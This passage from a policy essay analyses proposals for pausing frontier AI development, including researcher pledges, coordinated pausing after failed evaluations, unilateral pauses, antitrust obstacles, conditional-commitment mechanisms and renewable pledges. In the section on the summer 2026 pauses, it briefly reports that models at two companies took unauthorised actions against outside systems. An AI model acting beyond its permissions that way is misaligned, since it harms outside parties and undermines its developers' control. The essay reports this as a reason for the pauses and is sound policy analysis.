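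When the pledged months end, signatories have kept their promise and can return to capability work. The walk-out will have gained some time for safety research and government action, but nobody will have promised to continue. In discussion of the proposal, one reader estimated that the companies he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need their staff to join as well. Researchers may also lose influence over the pace of development as AI systems take on more of the research.

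The proposer argues that the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect, because a large number of signatures would show that people close to the technology were willing to risk their careers to slow it down, while a small number would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. But a small number would be weak evidence against self-regulation, since researchers might refuse to sign because of their visas or mortgages, or because they doubted that the pledge would work. A large number would be better evidence of willingness to take risks if signatories couldn't revoke so freely, since Barrett and Dannenberg's students pledged generously when a pledge cost them nothing.

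### A new pause after each failed test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a pause when a model fails a test. Evaluators would check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, hold back similar models, restrict access to those already released and stop publishing related research. Once warned, other developers would do the same with their own similar models. Investigators would then work out why the model had failed, and the developers would resume only after meeting a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

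The scheme has four versions:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor |
| Pausing requirements | The law | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett considered the mutual auditor especially promising and wanted a legal requirement eventually.

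The researchers' pledge would take effect once, but under this scheme developers would start a new pause "whenever, and each time" a model failed. Suppose five developers each submit two models a year, and each model has an independent 5% chance of failing. Each year would then have about a 40% chance of at least one pause. A developer that paused only for its own failures would pause about once every ten years, compared with about once every two years under the scheme. Four out of five of the scheme's pauses would follow another developer's failure.

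Every developer also has to comply again with each new pause. If each developer has a 95% chance of complying with a given pause, all five comply with one pause 77% of the time and with two in a row 60% of the time. Under a contract, a developer could pay the penalty and continue working. A leader might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, or a follower might do so to catch up. Developers could also keep improving their algorithms during a pause and make a sudden jump when it ended.

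Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a newer scheme in which a company must halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that its model is safe to deploy. This puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas under coordinated pausing, work continues until a test finds a danger. Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under commercial pressure, auditors might approve risky models based on little more than opinion.

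Westover objects that the scheme is like driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. The same objection applies to coordinated pausing, since developers would keep going until a model had the dangerous capability. A fixed-length pause doesn't depend on auditors detecting that capability, but it may last longer than necessary or end too soon.

### Stopping first or waiting for others

In the autumn of 2026, writers who all wanted AI development to slow down argued over whether a company should stop before its rivals agreed to. Scott Alexander had complained earlier about people who confuse pausing alone with pausing together. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes that the United States and China pause together, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused.

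In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) prefers a global pause, ideally one lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the companies most concerned about alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) to pause together for as long as they keep their joint lead over less careful companies. They would spend the time on alignment research with very advanced models, then release a superintelligence just before the others caught up. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if a global pause doesn't come in time.

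He uses "SURA" for the view that companies, employees and countries must stop unilaterally and raise awareness, with no plan for what happens if the race continues. He objects that a careful company that stops may give up the lead that his second plan depends on, and do little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a different unilateral pause, which does include such a plan. A leading company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It would move staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if others didn't follow. The company could begin with a definition of the pause that suited its existing teams, and work with others to strengthen it later.

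Irving also disputes Alexander's view that companies would find it easier to agree to a conditional pause than to stop. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to judge whether its rivals have done enough and how they will respond, and he thinks companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. If three developers must each judge whether the other two have stopped, they make six judgements. Even if each is 90% likely to be right, all six will be right only about 53% of the time. A shared auditor would make only three judgements, which raises the figure to about 73%.

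Irving's own proposal has the same problem, because a company that stops first must later decide whether others have followed. But a company that has already stopped may stay stopped until it is clear that the others won't join, whereas developers waiting for clear evidence before they stop will keep racing.

Stopping first is worthwhile if it is sufficiently more persuasive than an offer. Suppose again that a six-month pause costs a developer 60, at 10 a month, and is worth 185 if enough others join. A conditional offer costs nothing if it fails. A developer that stops first loses 10 for each month it waits before giving up. It does better to stop first when the chance that others join is above these levels:

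| Chance that a conditional offer succeeds | Chance needed if the developer waits one month | Chance needed if it waits three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 19% |
| 10% | 17% | 27% |
| 30% | 35% | 44% |
| 50% | 54% | 60% |

With a one-month wait, stopping needs a chance of success only about four to seven percentage points higher than offering to stop. That supports Irving's short pause with an exit. But if a month of its lead were worth 40 to the developer, and an offer had a 10% chance of success, stopping would need a 32% chance. Alexander's case is therefore strongest when leads are short and valuable. With an open-ended pause, a developer could lose its whole lead.

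The pauses of summer 2026 don't settle how much one company's stopping persuades others to stop. After OpenAI's two-week pause in August, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Some people in the industry credited the employees' open letter for the pauses. But both companies' models had just taken unauthorised actions against outside systems, so each company had its own reason to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

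Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that a global pause is the best outcome but will probably not happen, so the fallback matters. Both consider this Alexander's strongest point. Mowshowitz argues, however, that the two plans conflict less than Alexander thinks. Raising awareness, educating politicians, developing verification technology and persuading companies to take alignment seriously would help both, though to different degrees. He thinks reasonable calls to stop would probably help even the fallback on balance. In his view, anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

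Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more basic objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that until the last moment, the fallback plan is the same as racing, because a company that believes it is one of the good ones speeds up to stay ahead of the bad ones. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted the same way, and this plan fails that test. For example, if every developer in a group considered itself the most careful, each would have a reason to continue.

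Alexander replied that he had repeatedly ranked a mutual pause first and a pause among the leading companies second, and accepted that the companies might fail to arrange one. But he argued that failing to reach a bargain was no reason for the better side to surrender. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask one to do so while its enemies kept theirs. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes this reply and instead compares the race to drug cartels arming to overthrow Mexico's government while a militia arms to do so first and restore democracy afterwards. Pace argues that the government should disarm both.

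These analogies make different assumptions about what a careful company's lead is worth. A country's nuclear weapons may deter an attack, so a country that disarms alone can become less safe. If a careful company could use its lead to make a superintelligence safe, stopping alone would also reduce safety. If no company can control what it is building, the lead protects nobody, and the careful company is one more source of danger. Mowshowitz seems right to be unsure which is true. This uncertainty makes Irving's limited pause attractive, because the company risks part of its lead without committing to lose all of it.

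### What antitrust law allows

American companies also face a legal obstacle to pausing together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn some outright, including many agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that courts could condemn a joint pause outright, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

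Safety may not be a defence. An engineers' association once banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might treat catastrophic risk from AI differently, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the harm done, and lawsuits from states that aren't bound by federal enforcement policy.

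The legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a contract among rivals, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. A formal agreement is riskiest, and the notification duties, verification and penalties needed to make it work would also help to prove that it existed. Irving's kind of pause is therefore legally safer than a binding conditional pledge, regardless of which would work better.

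Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make their commitments independently, have an auditor relay warnings, and avoid retaliating against companies that don't take part. The last precaution would rule out a penalty like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright. They have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked them to protect safety work. Guidance would reassure companies but wouldn't bind the states. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest remedy, though in June he thought it the least likely in the near term. If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, those that stopped would be obeying the law instead of conspiring. He opposes a general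 exemption for AI companies, which could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

### Commitments that depend on one another

Even if a law or contract makes their promises binding, two developers that each promise to stop if the other does can both keep their word without either stopping. Economists have designed rules that turn such promises into action.

*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) studies a single round in which all players simultaneously commit to rules that set their own contributions according to what the others contribute. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players could all gain by changing their rules together. Heitzig proves that these equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes in the *core*, which are those that no group could improve on for all its members by acting separately. Players can also reach these outcomes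 through simple individual learning.

This is a stronger kind of stability than an ordinary Nash equilibrium provides. In the five-player game, nobody contributing is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because three players could all gain by switching together.

Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, studies a repeated mechanism. In each period, every player submits two statements, each saying how much it will contribute if the others contribute at least a stated total. The mechanism chooses at random among the outcomes that fit at least one statement from every player. If no outcome fits, everyone falls back to business as usual. The mechanism then rewrites all the statements to match the chosen outcome and announces them as the starting point for the next period.

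Three developers could use this to lengthen their waiting periods. Suppose each now waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next one, would not wait under business as usual, and would prefer that everyone waited 60 days. Each submits the statements "14 days if the others' waits total at least 28" and "60 days if they total at least 120". The mechanism may choose either 14 or 60 days for everyone. No developer can end up waiting 60 days while the others wait 14, so offering the longer period carries no risk.

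Once the mechanism selects 60 days, it changes every developer's statement to an offer to wait 60 days if the other two offer a total of 120. If one developer then offers only 14 days, the total for each of the others is 74, so their conditions fail. No one waits, and the developer that cut its offer likes this less than 60 days for all. If each developer could make only one statement, the group could get stuck at 14 days, because a developer would have to withdraw its existing offer to propose a better one.

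In a single round this mechanism has many equilibria, including business as usual. Oechssler proves that, when repeated, it eventually reaches outcomes where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off, even if the players don't know one another's preferences. The proof assumes that players expect others to stick to their announced statements, change their own only in ways that wouldn't make them worse off if that expectation held, and avoid statements that others could exploit. Convergence may be slow, and Oechssler calls the paper very preliminary. Related mechanisms have worked in experiments with groups of up to 15, and a variant raised more than €60,000 for Ukraine. Each donor promised a number of euros on condition that at least that many people promised at least as much.

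Two features of the model fit AI poorly. Players make their pledges conditional on the others' total contribution, but the value of a pause depends on which developers join. Oechssler notes that players could name individual contributors, but only by writing long lists of conditions. The proof also requires that a larger contribution never harms another player. If a careful developer's pause lets a careless one take the lead, a third developer may be worse off.

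Both authors also assume that commitments bind. Oechssler suggests that countries could bind themselves through their own laws, and smaller groups through contracts or refundable deposits. These arrangements demand less than a world government, but a country can repeal its law, and a company may prefer to lose its deposit. In the earlier example, a developer gained 367.5 by resuming for a month. If the chance of discovery were one in three, the deposit would have to exceed 1,102.5 to make cheating unprofitable. Without inspectors to identify who has resumed, no deposit would be large enough.

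### Renewing a pledge

Developers can also split a long commitment into short ones by promising to abstain for three months and deciding again at the end. Each renewal is a new decision to begin together, with a stated threshold and a new list of signatures.

Short pledges are easier to accept. In the earlier case, a pivotal developer's monthly gain from resuming starts at 60 and rises by 10% a month, while restraint stays worth 185 a month. The developer would refuse a two-year pledge because it would give up about 5,310 for benefits of 4,440. But it would accept a three-month pledge and renew it three times, producing a year of restraint. It would then leave, because over the next three months it would give up 623 for benefits of 555.

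A binding 21-month pledge would still be worth signing at the start, since it would cost about 3,840 and bring 3,885. It would hold the developer nine months longer than quarterly renewals would. Developers that can make binding promises should therefore choose the longest term that the necessary signatories will accept. Developers that can't make such promises have less reason to insist on a long term, because a signatory may leave when its costs rise, regardless of the term it agreed to.

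Renewal also gives developers more reason to keep their pledges near the end of a period. If everyone knows that restraint will end in December, a developer that resumes in November gives up little of the others' future restraint. If they expect to renew in December, a developer that resumes early also risks losing the others' restraint in later periods. At each review, developers can tighten a perplexity limit that has become too lenient, add a newcomer to the required signatories or replace an inspection method that no longer gives enough warning.

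Each review date also gives developers a chance to leave. If every signature is necessary, one developer can demand concessions from the rest in return for renewing. The developers can reduce this power by choosing what happens when they disagree. If the pledge lapses unless all five renew, the developer most eager to resume makes the final decision. If it continues unless three of the five vote to end it, one optimistic developer can't release the others, but someone must be able to enforce the result on that developer.
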